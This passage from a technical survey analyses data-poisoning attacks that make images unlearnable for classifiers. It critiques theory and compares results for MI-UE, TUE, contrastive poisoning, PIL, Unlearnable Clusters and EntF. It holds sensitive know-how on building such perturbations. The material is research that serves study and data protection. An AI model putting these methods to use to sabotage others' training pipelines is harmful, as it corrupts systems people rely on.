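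The proxy does not establish the hypothesis, because a network that has learned to classify images by patterns no larger than 8/255 will be sensitive to small changes whether or not it is linear. AR's noise is not linearly separable, yet it produced an extra loss of 25.15 points at 1/255, almost the largest of the eight. Sensitivity to faint patterns explains that result at least as well as linearity does.

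### The mutual-information account

The 2026 alternative from Zhu and colleagues compares two feature vectors from the same poisoned network: $Z$, for a clean image, and $Z'$, for its perturbed version. Their mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Z,Z') = H(Z') - H(Z'\mid Z).$$

Here $H(Z')$ is the entropy of the perturbed features, which measures how spread out they are, and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the entropy that remains once $Z$ is known. If the perturbation alone determines $Z'$, two perturbed photographs of frogs can have the same features even if the clean photographs are very different. The proposal is that unlearnable examples work by lowering $I(Z,Z')$.

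Mutual information is difficult to minimise directly, so the paper looks for a substitute. It assumes that the perturbed features of each class $Y$ are close to a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$, which records how widely they scatter and in which directions. The entropy of a Gaussian has a simple formula, and substituting it gives

$$I(Z,Z') \le \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y - H(Z'\mid Z) + \text{error},$$

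where $d$ is now the number of feature coordinates and the error term grows with the distance from a Gaussian. Tighter clusters have a smaller $\det\Sigma_Y$, so they lower the second term. This is the theoretical case for the MI-UE loss.

The theorem has a plus sign before $H(Z'\mid Z)$, but the proof has a minus sign, which agrees with the definition. The paper treats this term as a constant on the grounds that it depends only on the perturbation method and the training algorithm, both fixed in advance. But tightening the clusters changes the perturbations, and therefore changes $H(Z'\mid Z)$. If every perturbed feature vector shrinks to half its length, the covariance term and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ fall by the same amount, so the mutual information does not change.

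For an example with one coordinate, let $Z' = aZ + N$, where $Z$ has variance 1 and $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $v$. If $Z$ is also Gaussian, the mutual information between $Z$ and $Z'$ is $\frac12\log(1+a^2/v)$, which depends only on the ratio $a^2/v$.

| | Variance of $Z'$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $v=1$ | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| Weaker content: $a=0.1$, $v=1$ | 1.01 | 0.005 |
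| Less noise: $a=1$, $v=0.1$ | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Reducing the content's contribution shrinks the cluster by nearly the same amount as reducing the noise's contribution, but mutual information almost vanishes in the first case and more than triples in the second. Tightness alone does not determine the result, so the covariance bound does not solve the neural-collapse puzzle.

### The missing label information

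The proof also omits a term that matters for accuracy. It replaces $I(Z,Z')$ with the average mutual information within each class. If the perturbed features reveal the label, as they do once the network fits its training data, the chain rule of information theory gives

$$I(Z,Z') = I(Z,Y) + I(Z,Z'\mid Y).$$

The first term, $I(Z,Y)$, is the information that clean features carry about the label. When a poison works, clean features no longer reveal the label, so this term falls towards zero. The paper instead assumes that clean features reveal the label completely, which makes the term the constant $H(Y)$, or $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten equally common classes. Dropping a constant would not affect the argument for tighter clusters, but the assumption fails for working poisons, which the theory is meant to explain.

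The remaining within-class term has no fixed relation to accuracy. Under perfect neural collapse on clean data, all frog images have the same features, so the within-class information is zero, but the classifier can still be perfectly accurate.

A second theorem connects mutual information to the risk $\mathcal{R}$, the expected error of the network:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{clean}} \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{poisoned}} - 4\,I(Z,Z') + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac12 D.$$

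The quantity $D$ measures how far apart the distributions of clean and poisoned features are and cannot exceed 2. Lower mutual information makes the right side larger, and Zhu and colleagues use this to explain the higher clean risk. However, a larger upper bound allows a higher risk without implying that the risk actually rises.

The bound also seems too strong to be true. Suppose a linear feature extractor produces 512 coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class, and poisoning adds independent noise of variance 1 to each. This satisfies the theorem's conditions. The mutual information within a class is $512\times\frac12\log 2\approx 177$, and the theorem would put the clean risk below about −700, although risk cannot be negative. The error is probably in a step of the proof that equates a continuous variable's mutual information with itself, which is infinite, to its entropy.

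### Measurements on ten kinds of noise

The measurements can be informative even if the theorems are not. For each class, Zhu and colleagues projected the clean and perturbed features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information between the resulting numbers with a 100-bin histogram, and averaged the estimates. They then averaged across classes.

The table compares their estimates with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It also shows the share of labels that a linear network can fit, both from the noise alone and from the noisy images. SEM is a successor to REM, GUE derives its noise from game theory, and TUE adds a term that clusters the noise by class.

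| Noise | Clean test accuracy (%) | Estimated mutual information | Linear fit, noise alone (%) | Linear fit, noisy images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 0.712 | – | 47.99 |
| Random | 94.11 | 0.675 | – | – |
| EM | 24.17 | 0.640 | 99.32 | 99.37 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 0.613 | 99.94 | 95.02 |
| REM | 22.94 | 0.629 | 92.97 | 81.46 |
| AR | 17.41 | 0.562 | 42.09 | 48.13 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 0.575 | 96.66 | 83.01 |
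| GUE | 12.04 | 0.590 | 98.92 | 99.63 |
| TUE | 11.25 | 0.609 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AP | 11.21 | 0.587 | 86.53 | 56.96 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 0.497 | 99.89 | 99.91 |

All nine poisons lower the mutual information estimate more than random noise does. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy, where 1 would mean the methods rank in the same order on both. Linear separability correlates much less with the fall in accuracy, at only 0.03 when measured on the noise alone and 0.28 when measured on the noisy images.

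The difference between the mutual-information and separability correlations is smaller than it appears. The 0.78 for mutual information includes random noise as a tenth method, which is an easy case because it barely changes either quantity. The separability correlations cover only the nine poisons, and for those nine the mutual-information correlation is 0.70. It falls to 0.57 without MI-UE, which was designed to lower mutual information. With eight methods, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven.

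Individual methods also rank differently by estimated mutual information than by accuracy. TUE lowers accuracy to 11.25% with an estimate of 0.609, while AR has a lower estimate, 0.562, but leaves accuracy at 17.41%. Adversarial training, a defence in which the victim trains on worst-case versions of each image, provides a clearer exception. EM reduces the estimate by almost the same amount under ordinary training (0.072) as under adversarial training (0.073), but accuracy falls by 70 points in the first case and half a point in the second. Random noise accounts for more of the fall in the estimate under adversarial training (0.052, against 0.038), but the remaining falls still differ far less than the falls in accuracy.

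The absolute values are not very reliable. A histogram with 100 bins on each axis has 10,000 cells, and with only 5,000 images per class, two independent and evenly spread variables would appear to have a mutual information of about 1 instead of 0. Much of each figure in the table may therefore be estimation error. Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurements with three other estimators, which gave different values but the same broad pattern, with clean data highest and MI-UE lowest.

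The paper's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that added a small network to the optimisation of EM and AP to estimate mutual information, then adjusted the perturbations to lower that estimate. Clean test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% for EM and from 11.21% to 10.01% for AP. This shows that a mutual-information term can strengthen a poison, though the term may also change the perturbations in other ways. EM with the extra term also does less damage than plain AP, despite having lower mutual information (0.534 against 0.587).

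### Deeper networks

Deeper networks can amplify small pixel changes more, so under both accounts the poisoning should harm them more. Zhu and colleagues tested six architectures and found that the falls in accuracy and mutual information both tend to increase with depth. But deeper networks also start from a higher accuracy, so they have more to lose. The table therefore gives the damage as a share of each network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing.

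| Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | EM: share lost | EM: fall in mutual information | MI-UE: share lost | MI-UE: fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.13 | 24% | 0.037 | 9% | 0.038 |
| Two layers | 56.15 | 51% | 0.045 | 83% | 0.058 |
| Three layers | 62.41 | 63% | 0.048 | 97% | 0.069 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 77% | 0.058 | 100% | 0.133 |
| VGG-11 | 91.44 | 80% | 0.072 | 99% | 0.159 |
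| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 83% | 0.072 | 100% | 0.215 |

Depth still has an effect after this correction, but most of it appears within the first few layers. MI-UE already removes 97% of the usable accuracy of a three-layer network. The fall in mutual information is three times as large in ResNet-18, although there was almost no usable accuracy left to remove. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy under MI-UE stays at about 9.9% while the fall in mutual information grows from 0.215 to 0.270.

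The linear victims' feature extractor leaves the image unchanged, so the mutual information depends only on the pixels. All four poisons that the paper tested on these victims lower it by 0.037 to 0.038, but the loss of accuracy ranges from 2.5 points for MI-UE to 7.0 for EM. Something other than mutual information must account for that difference.

### Gradients within a class

Liu and colleagues looked for effects of poisoning in the gradients, which determine how each image would change the network's weights. For networks trained on clean or poisoned data, they computed the gradient for each clean training image and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients within a class. Clean training gave similarities between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the class. The eight poisoning methods gave values between 0.27 and 0.73, with AR the highest.

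They interpret the high gradient similarity as a loss of diversity, with the poisoned network learning much the same thing from every image of a class. This is consistent with features that ignore image content, but the similarity may be a result of poor generalisation rather than its cause. A poisoned network misclassifies most clean images, often in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on PIL put most test images into a few classes, such as car, bird and truck. If a network classifies nearly every frog as a truck, the gradient for each frog image will push the weights away from "truck" and towards "frog", so the gradients will be similar. A clean network makes few errors, and its remaining gradients reflect the peculiarities of each image. Comparing poisoned networks with equally inaccurate networks trained on random labels would help to separate the two explanations.

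They also measured when the content stops mattering, by training networks on poisoned data and comparing the average gradients for the clean and perturbed versions of the same batches. The similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training. With AR and two methods based on adversarial examples, it was almost exactly 1 for the first two epochs, so the perturbations made almost no difference at that stage. By the tenth epoch, it was between −0.10 and 0.01 for all eight methods. By that point, an update that helped the network fit the perturbed images did almost nothing to help it fit the clean ones.

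### The loss landscape

Ye and colleagues studied the same transition by tracking the weights. They trained a single-layer linear network on artificial data with 12 numbers per example and an added shortcut. The weights first moved towards a good solution, then drifted away from it. The researchers also measured how sensitive the training loss is to each layer's weights. For each layer, they searched for the weight change of length at most 0.05 that alters the loss most, and called the size of the resulting change in loss the layer's sharpness-aware learnability. A low value means that the loss is flat around the current weights, so updating them achieves little.

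The unlearnable distance compares datasets using a threshold taken from clean training. It is the number of parameters above that threshold during poisoned training divided by the number above it during clean training. The ratio should be small for an effective poison. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.187 for EM and 0.343 for the synthetic linearly separable noise, which agrees with the idea that the network stops learning early. But the class-targeted version of AP had a ratio of 1.639 even though it lowered accuracy to 29.85%.

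Ye and colleagues respond that these adversarial poisons are not true unlearnable examples, because the network still learns, but from the wrong features. This agrees with the relabelling experiment by Fowl and colleagues, in which AP's perturbations carried usable information about another class. The response also means that flatness cannot explain availability attacks in general. The results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet are harder to dismiss, because all six poisons lowered accuracy to 5% or less there, but only EM had a ratio below 1.

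Any dataset that is easy to fit should also produce a flat loss landscape. Flatness is measured using the loss on the perturbed training data. A shortcut brings this loss close to zero, where small changes in the weights usually have little effect. The flatness may therefore simply result from the model learning a shortcut.

Ye and colleagues doubt that shortcuts explain everything, partly because perturbations from EM, AR and a method that alters a single pixel did little harm to the performance of networks trained on several tasks at once. The team trained the networks on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide images into regions. This result fits the shortcut account quite well. A pattern that predicts an image's class doesn't help to estimate how far away a wall is, so the depth task still provides a strong signal to learn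 the image's content, and the layers that the tasks share can pass what they learn to the classifier.

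## Other ways to impose class clusters

FC-EM and MI-UE cluster the features that a surrogate network computes from the perturbed data. If these clusters depend only on the perturbations, a poisoner could instead cluster the perturbations directly. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a loss for this, the class-wise separability discriminant, in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*.

### Clustering the noise itself

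Let $c_k$ be the average perturbation of class $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the average Euclidean distance of that class's perturbations from $c_k$. For $M$ classes, the discriminant is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{\|c_i-c_j\|_2}.$$

This measure is small when each class's perturbations are close together and the class centres are far apart. Its formula does not use the images, so the poisoner can compute it without a network.

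In a simple example, two classes contain two-pixel images, with perturbations in units of 1/255. Class A has the perturbations (6, 2) and (6, −2), so its centre is (6, 0) and its spread is 2. Class B has the perturbations (−6, 2) and (−6, −2), so its centre is (−6, 0) and its spread is also 2. The centres are 12 apart, so the discriminant is $(2+2)/12 \approx 0.33$. Halving the second coordinates reduces both spreads to 1 and the discriminant to 0.17.

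For two classes of equal size, this number is also an upper bound on the error rate of a linear classifier that draws its boundary halfway between the centres. The classifier can get a perturbation wrong only if it lies at least half the distance between the centres from its own centre. At most a share $2\sigma_k/\|c_A-c_B\|$ of class $k$ can be that far away, and averaging this over both classes gives the discriminant. At 0.17, the classifier therefore gets at least 83% of the perturbations right. A linear classifier can also be perfect when the discriminant is high. For example, it can separate the perturbations (1, 8) and (1, −8) from (−1, 8) and (−1, −8) by the sign of the first coordinate, but their discriminant is 8.

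Halving every perturbation halves both the spreads and the gaps, so the discriminant doesn't change. With a distance penalty like the one used for point clouds, a poisoner who relied on the discriminant alone could therefore shrink the perturbations almost to zero. This would not work with the collision loss, because the features also depend on the content of the examples, and tiny perturbations cannot cluster them. TUE, the method that Ren and colleagues built on the discriminant, uses a hard limit of 8/255 instead of a distance penalty, so it has no term that favors smaller perturbations within that limit.

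### Victims who train without labels

The discriminant is half of TUE's loss, and the other half is there because a scraper can avoid most availability attacks by ignoring the labels at first. The scraper trains a feature extractor with SimCLR, then fits a linear layer to the fixed features (linear probing). In Ren and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, EM lowered the accuracy of supervised training from 93.79% to 14.74%, but that of SimCLR only from 90.04% to 89.79%. SimCLR trains the extractor to distinguish individual images, including two images of frogs, so a pattern that all frog images share doesn't help.

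He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, gave SimCLR a shortcut of its own. Their method, Contrastive Poisoning, works like EM with the contrastive loss in place of cross-entropy:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(g_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The loss falls when the two altered copies of an image have similar features, so the poisoner looks for a perturbation that makes the copies easy to match. The perturbation has to survive the cropping and recolouring that produce the copies, so the poisoner computes its gradient through those operations. One can think of each image as a class whose members are its altered copies. The victim's network learns to match the copies by their noise. He et al. found that the cosine distance between copies of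 a poisoned image was close to zero, while for clean images it could be as large as one. The noise does not cluster by the images' class labels, and a linear classifier cannot separate it.

This version needs no labels and lowers SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 44.9%. Noise computed with SimCLR is much less effective against other contrastive methods. MoCo still reaches 82.0% and BYOL 85.4%; both compare the network's features with those of a slowly updated copy of itself. A second version uses the labels to add the same noise to every image of a class. When this noise is computed with BYOL, all three methods reach only 57–62%. Even when it is computed with SimCLR, it lowers supervised accuracy to 10.2%.

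TUE adds the discriminant to the version with a separate perturbation for each image. It trains the surrogate on the contrastive loss alone and optimises the perturbations to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_S$. The table gives the clean test accuracies, in percent, that Ren and colleagues measured.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 supervised | CIFAR-100 supervised | CIFAR-10 SimCLR | CIFAR-100 SimCLR |
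|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79 | 74.49 | 90.04 | 63.68 |
| EM | 14.74 | 5.23 | 89.79 | 62.00 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 92.86 | 72.17 | 47.78 | 16.68 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 0.76 | 52.38 | 19.51 |

The methods in the last two rows differ mainly in the discriminant, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on clustering. Adding the discriminant lowers supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.86% to 10.67%, but makes the poisoning slightly less effective against SimCLR.

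The discriminant does not depend on the images, so the perturbations also work on images they were not computed for. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations within each class of CIFAR-10, accuracy with EM rose from 15.88% to 30.74%, while accuracy with TUE stayed at about 10%. When they applied the CIFAR-10 perturbations to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy was 9.77% with TUE and 27.59% with EM. An owner who keeps receiving new images could therefore reuse old perturbations. In a third test, the images received perturbations from other classes, and accuracy with TUE was still 10.90%. That result makes sense only if every image in a class received its perturbation from the same other class, which the printed formula does not require.

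### Ordinary losses with stronger augmentation

Contrastive losses take a lot of computation to optimise because they need large batches and long training. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) avoid them in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* by computing the cross-entropy losses of EM and AP on images altered as strongly as in SimCLR, with random resizing, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. They call the results AUE (augmented unlearnable examples) and AAP (augmented adversarial poisoning).

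The idea rests on the observation that training a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy on strongly altered images also lowered its contrastive loss. The paper also gives a theorem for a simplified network, but the measured loss curves are better evidence because the printed bound fails in an easy case. Suppose there are ten classes, the features of each class are a different coordinate vector, and the last layer passes them on unchanged. The classification error is then zero and the bound on the contrastive loss is about 0.07, but the actual loss is 0.31 when the negative example comes from another class and 0.69 when it comes from the same class.

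Grey conversion causes most of the accuracy drop produced by AUE's three alterations. With all three at zero strength, SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10. Grey conversion alone reduced this to 58.7%, and all three together reduced it to 52.4%. Resizing alone weakened the poison, raising accuracy to 88.7%. In AAP, by contrast, resizing strengthened the poison most.

Wang and colleagues judge an attack by the best accuracy a scraper can get after trying several training methods. In the table, "contrastive" is the highest clean test accuracy, in percent, among SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. SimSiam is a contrastive-style method that uses no negatives. AP and AAP are the class-targeted variants, and the hours are for one NVIDIA 3090 GPU.

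| Attack | CIFAR-10 supervised | CIFAR-10 contrastive | CIFAR-100 supervised | CIFAR-100 contrastive | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning (SimCLR) | 94.5 | 79.5 | 74.7 | 30.7 | 48 |
| TUE (MoCo) | 10.1 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| AP | 9.5 | 53.8 | 3.2 | 28.8 | – |
| AUE | 18.9 | 58.2 | 6.9 | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| AAP | 9.2 | 43.3 | 7.3 | 21.3 | 2.2 |

AUE takes about a third as long as TUE and does slightly better against contrastive training, but worse against supervised training. Its advantage grows with image size. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, no training method got above 7.5% accuracy on AUE-poisoned images, compared with 77.8% for supervised training on clean images. Two-dimensional plots of the noise show less separation between classes for AUE and AAP than for EM and AP, so tighter clusters in the noise do not always make a stronger poison.

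The accuracies reported for contrastive learning depend heavily on the data used for linear probing. He et al. fitted the linear layer to clean images and found that AP lowered SimCLR's accuracy only to 81.5%, whereas Wang et al. fitted it to poisoned images and measured 48.4%. Wang et al. confirm that probing with clean images weakens AP, AUE and AAP but not Contrastive Poisoning or TUE. Under the attacks based on cross-entropy, the extractor evidently still computes useful features from clean images, but these differ so much from the poisoned features that a layer fitted to one set fails on the other. Contrastive Poisoning and TUE damage the extractor itself. A scraper with some clean labelled images could therefore weaken the cross-entropy attacks but not these two.

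### Clusters in place of classes

All the supervised attacks assume that the scraper will use the owner's labels. But a scraper might label photographs only "cat" or "dog" when the owner had labeled them by breed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues address this case in *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023). They tested EM, AP and three other methods on six datasets, using labels predicted by a surrogate model to compute the noise. On Oxford Pets, which has 37 cat and dog breeds, EM lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 62.31% to 52.96%.

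Their own method finds groups in the data. A pretrained surrogate computes the features of every image, and the k-means algorithm divides them into ten clusters with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$. For each cluster $C_i$, a small generator network $G$ turns fixed random noise $\eta$ into one perturbation that all images in the cluster share. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\phi_i$ to move these images towards the centre of the next cluster:

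$$\min_{\phi_i}\sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(g(x+G(\eta;\phi_i)),\;\mu_{i+1}\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and the last cluster moves to the first centre. This resembles the collision loss in pulling a group of features together, but the meeting point lies in the territory of another group, as in class-targeted AP.

With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method reduced accuracy on Pets to 12.21%. With CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, accuracy fell to 4.69%, not far above the 2.7% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed near chance when the researchers regrouped the breeds into as few as five classes. The attack was weaker on a 100-class part of ImageNet, where the CLIP version reduced accuracy from 77.76% to 39.78%. These perturbations can be as large as 16/255, twice the usual budget, so the figures are not comparable with those of TUE or MI-UE.

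The shortcut explanation doesn't fully account for one measurement. The network trained on the poisoned Pets classified more than 60% of perturbed test images correctly, although it failed on clean ones. Ten shared perturbations can identify at most ten of the 37 breeds, so a network that relied only on them would get at most about 27% right. The network must also have learned something about the animals, but it could use this only when the perturbations were present.

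### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

The methods so far use deep surrogates, at least for part of the loss. Liu and colleagues' PIL replaces the surrogate with a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}(x)=xW$, which has no constants and acts directly on the pixels. The poisoner trains it on the clean images for 30 iterations, freezes it, and then takes 30 PGD steps to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),\qquad\lambda=0.9.$$

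The cross-entropy part creates the shortcut. The other part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal, so this part is lowest when the classifier assigns equal probability to every class for $x-\delta$. Here $x-\delta$ is the image the owner publishes, but with the perturbation subtracted instead of added. The step size is 8/255 in the main text but a tenth of that in the appendix.

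Suppose there are two classes and the linear scores of a clean image favour the correct one by 2. A perturbation that favours the wrong class by 2 makes the published image neutral, which minimises the KL part of the loss. The cross-entropy part keeps falling as the perturbation's margin grows. At $\lambda=0.9$ the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.7, if the budget allows it, and the published image then favours the wrong class by about 1.7. PIL is therefore similar to AP, which also gives images the features of wrong classes and keeps their labels. Because the cross-entropy part does not depend on the image, it pushes all perturbations of a class in nearly the same direction, which clusters the noise by class without an explicit clustering loss.

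PIL computes its CIFAR-10 perturbations in 40 seconds, while EM took about 27 minutes, class-targeted AP 11 hours and REM 15 hours. Zhu and colleagues report MI-UE's running time relative to EM's, and by that ratio MI-UE would take about 60 times as long as PIL. The table gives the clean test accuracy, in percent, of five victim networks trained on PIL's images. The same networks reach 90–94% on CIFAR-10 and about 95–96% on SVHN when trained on clean data.

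| Victim | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.94 | 12.77 | 2.11 | 2.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.19 | 20.32 | 1.18 | 2.26 |
| VGG-19 | 9.12 | 15.22 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.57 | 17.70 | 1.23 | 3.14 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 28.48 | 14.05 | 0.99 | 2.20 |

Liu and colleagues found that the perturbations still worked, though less well, when the linear classifier had random weights instead of trained ones. When the victim rotated its training images at random, the victim model's accuracy was 27.99% with perturbations made using the untrained classifier and 18.15% with those made using the trained one.

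### Is a deep feature loss necessary?

In their survey, Li and colleagues classify methods partly by whether they depend on a surrogate and on labels. Where the loss acts also matters for clustering.

| Method | What forms a cluster | Where the loss acts | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-EM, MI-UE | Class | Features | Yes |
| TUE | Class; copies of one image | Noise; features | Yes |
| Contrastive Poisoning, per image | Copies of one image | Features | No |
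| AUE, AAP | No explicit clusters | Outputs, after strong alterations | Yes |
| Unlearnable Clusters | Group found by k-means | Features | No |
| PIL | Class, as a by-product | Outputs of a linear classifier | Yes |

Poisoning supervised image training does not require a deep feature loss, since TUE's discriminant and PIL's linear classifier both reduce a ResNet-18 to near-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. The deep loss may still make the poison more reliable across victim models. A ResNet-50 reaches 20.32% accuracy under PIL and 9.98% under MI-UE, although the two papers trained their victims differently.

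Clustering the noise by class is not enough to defeat contrastive training. In Ren and colleagues' tests, synthetic linearly separable noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy only from 90.04% to 88.93%, and PIL's noise has much the same structure. The successful attacks optimised a contrastive loss or used a deep surrogate, which lets the poisoner find noise that changes the features and survives strong alterations.

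The case for a deep loss is strongest for point clouds. PIL's classifier does not suit them, because its scores depend on the order of the points. A poisoner could try a linear classifier on simple summaries of the shape, such as the number of points in each region of space. If that worked as well as FC-EM at the same Chamfer distance, the case for deep features would be weak for point clouds too.

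## The opposite geometry: making classes overlap

The class-wise methods described so far make the perturbed training data easy to classify. A poisoner can also make the data hard to classify by moving the features of different classes into the same region. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls such features entangled and names its attack EntF. The attack is designed for victims who use adversarial training, which defeats most poisons that rely on an easy pattern.

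### Push and pull

The poisoner first trains a surrogate and averages the clean features of each class $k$, which gives the class centre $\mu_k$. EntF then has two variants. Push moves each example's features away from its own class centre:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|_2.$$

Pull moves them towards the centre of the nearest other class, $y'$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|_2.$$

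Both act directly on the features, as the collision loss does, but they use Euclidean distance to a fixed point, so the poisoner can process each example separately and doesn't need large batches.

Suppose class A has four examples whose two-dimensional features are centred on (2, 0). Class B is its mirror image, centred on (−2, 0), with clean features at (−1, 0), (−3, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The budget lets each feature vector move by up to 2.

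| Class A, clean | After push | After pull |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (0.06, 0.51) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (0.06, −0.51) |

After pull, class B also has examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so two pairs with opposite labels coincide. Any classifier that sees only these features gets at least two of the eight examples wrong. The other two pairs are 0.12 apart instead of 4. Push mixes the classes less, because it moves an example into the other class only if the example already lies on the side facing that class. After push, a straight boundary can still classify seven of the eight correctly.

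Pull makes the classes overlap only when the budget limits the examples to moving part of the way to the opposite centre. If each vector could move by 5, every example would reach that centre, and the two classes would swap places and be perfectly separate again.

### Why overlap harms adversarial training

A victim who trains adversarially on the poisoned data solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{adv}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

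If the victim's budget $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is at least as large as the poisoner's, one of the allowed choices is $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The worst case is at least as bad as this one, so

$$\max_{\eta_i}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

A victim who gets the left side low has therefore also fitted the clean training images. This is a problem for a poisoner who relies on shortcuts, because a shortcut harms the victim only if the network can reach a low loss without learning the content. Under adversarial training, the poisoner's best option is to keep the loss high.

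Overlapping the classes can make adversarial training harder. If the poisoner has moved an airplane image 8/255 towards the birds, the victim's worst-case search during adversarial training can move it another 8/255 in the same direction. The network then has to recognise an airplane 16/255 away from the original photograph, twice the distance required by adversarial training on clean data.

The perturbation must also change features that an adversarially trained network uses. Such a network ignores fragile features, which a small perturbation can erase, and relies on sturdier ones. EntF's surrogate is therefore adversarially trained too. The command in the code that Wen and colleagues published sets its training budget to 4/255, half the poison budget of 8/255. An intermediate budget makes sense because an ordinary surrogate would let the poisoner move the features with fragile patterns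 that the victim ignores, while with a surrogate trained against the full 8/255, the features would probably move too little.

An ordinary victim learns its own feature extractor, so it can easily avoid this overlap. Two images that coincide in the surrogate's features still differ in thousands of pixel values, and one still looks like an airplane and the other like a bird. The victim can use any of these differences to separate them, including fragile ones. The coordinates in the sketch would limit the victim only if it had to use the surrogate's features.

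### How much accuracy EntF removes

EntF lowered the clean test accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points when both budgets were 8/255. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the effect of earlier methods, which implies that those methods lowered accuracy by about two points. They also equate the drop to discarding 83% of the training data, which would leave about 8,500 of the 50,000 images. They report that the attack also works on unseen architectures, against larger adversarial training budgets and when only part of the data is poisoned.

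ADVIN (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), an earlier poison for the same kind of victim, steers each class towards one consistent wrong label. A model adversarially trained on it reached over 90% accuracy on adversarially perturbed training images but under 1% on adversarially perturbed test images. Those figures measure robustness, so they are not comparable with EntF's loss of clean accuracy.

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested EntF on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of training. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

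| Victim's training | Clean data | EntF | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 85.10 | 75.72 | 9.38 |
| Ordinary | 94.45 | 91.96 | 2.49 |

The accuracy drop under adversarial training is smaller than in the original experiments but still substantial. Under ordinary training the drop is slight, and the resulting network, at 91.96%, is more accurate than one trained adversarially on clean data. A scraper who tries both methods will keep the ordinarily trained network. EntF alone therefore protects data only from scrapers who need a robust model, or who train adversarially because they expect a different poison. Wen and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack for owners who don't know which method the scraper will use.

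EntF also roughly fits the mutual-information account. On all four estimators that Zhu and colleagues used, its mutual information was close to that of clean data and well above that of the poisons that work under ordinary training.

### Why AP succeeds where EntF fails

Pull resembles AP, whose examples also carry the features of a wrong class under their original label. EntF's implementation reuses AP's gradient-descent code. But under ordinary training, AP lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21%, while EntF leaves it at 91.96%.

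The surrogates probably account for much of the difference. AP computes its perturbations on an ordinary network, which responds strongly to fragile patterns, so a perturbation of 8/255 can move an image all the way into the wrong class, as the movement of 5 does in the sketch. An ordinary victim can easily fit the training data by associating the wrong class's fragile pattern with the original label, but this makes it misclassify clean images.

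EntF's hardened surrogate responds much less to fragile patterns, so the perturbations contain fewer of them and move the features only part of the way. The poisoned data therefore contain few misleading patterns that an ordinary victim can easily learn. Wen and colleagues likewise attribute the contrast to the different roles of fragile and robust features. One could separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the loss by running pull on an ordinary surrogate and AP on a hardened one, with everything else equal.

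### FD-AP: raising the collision loss

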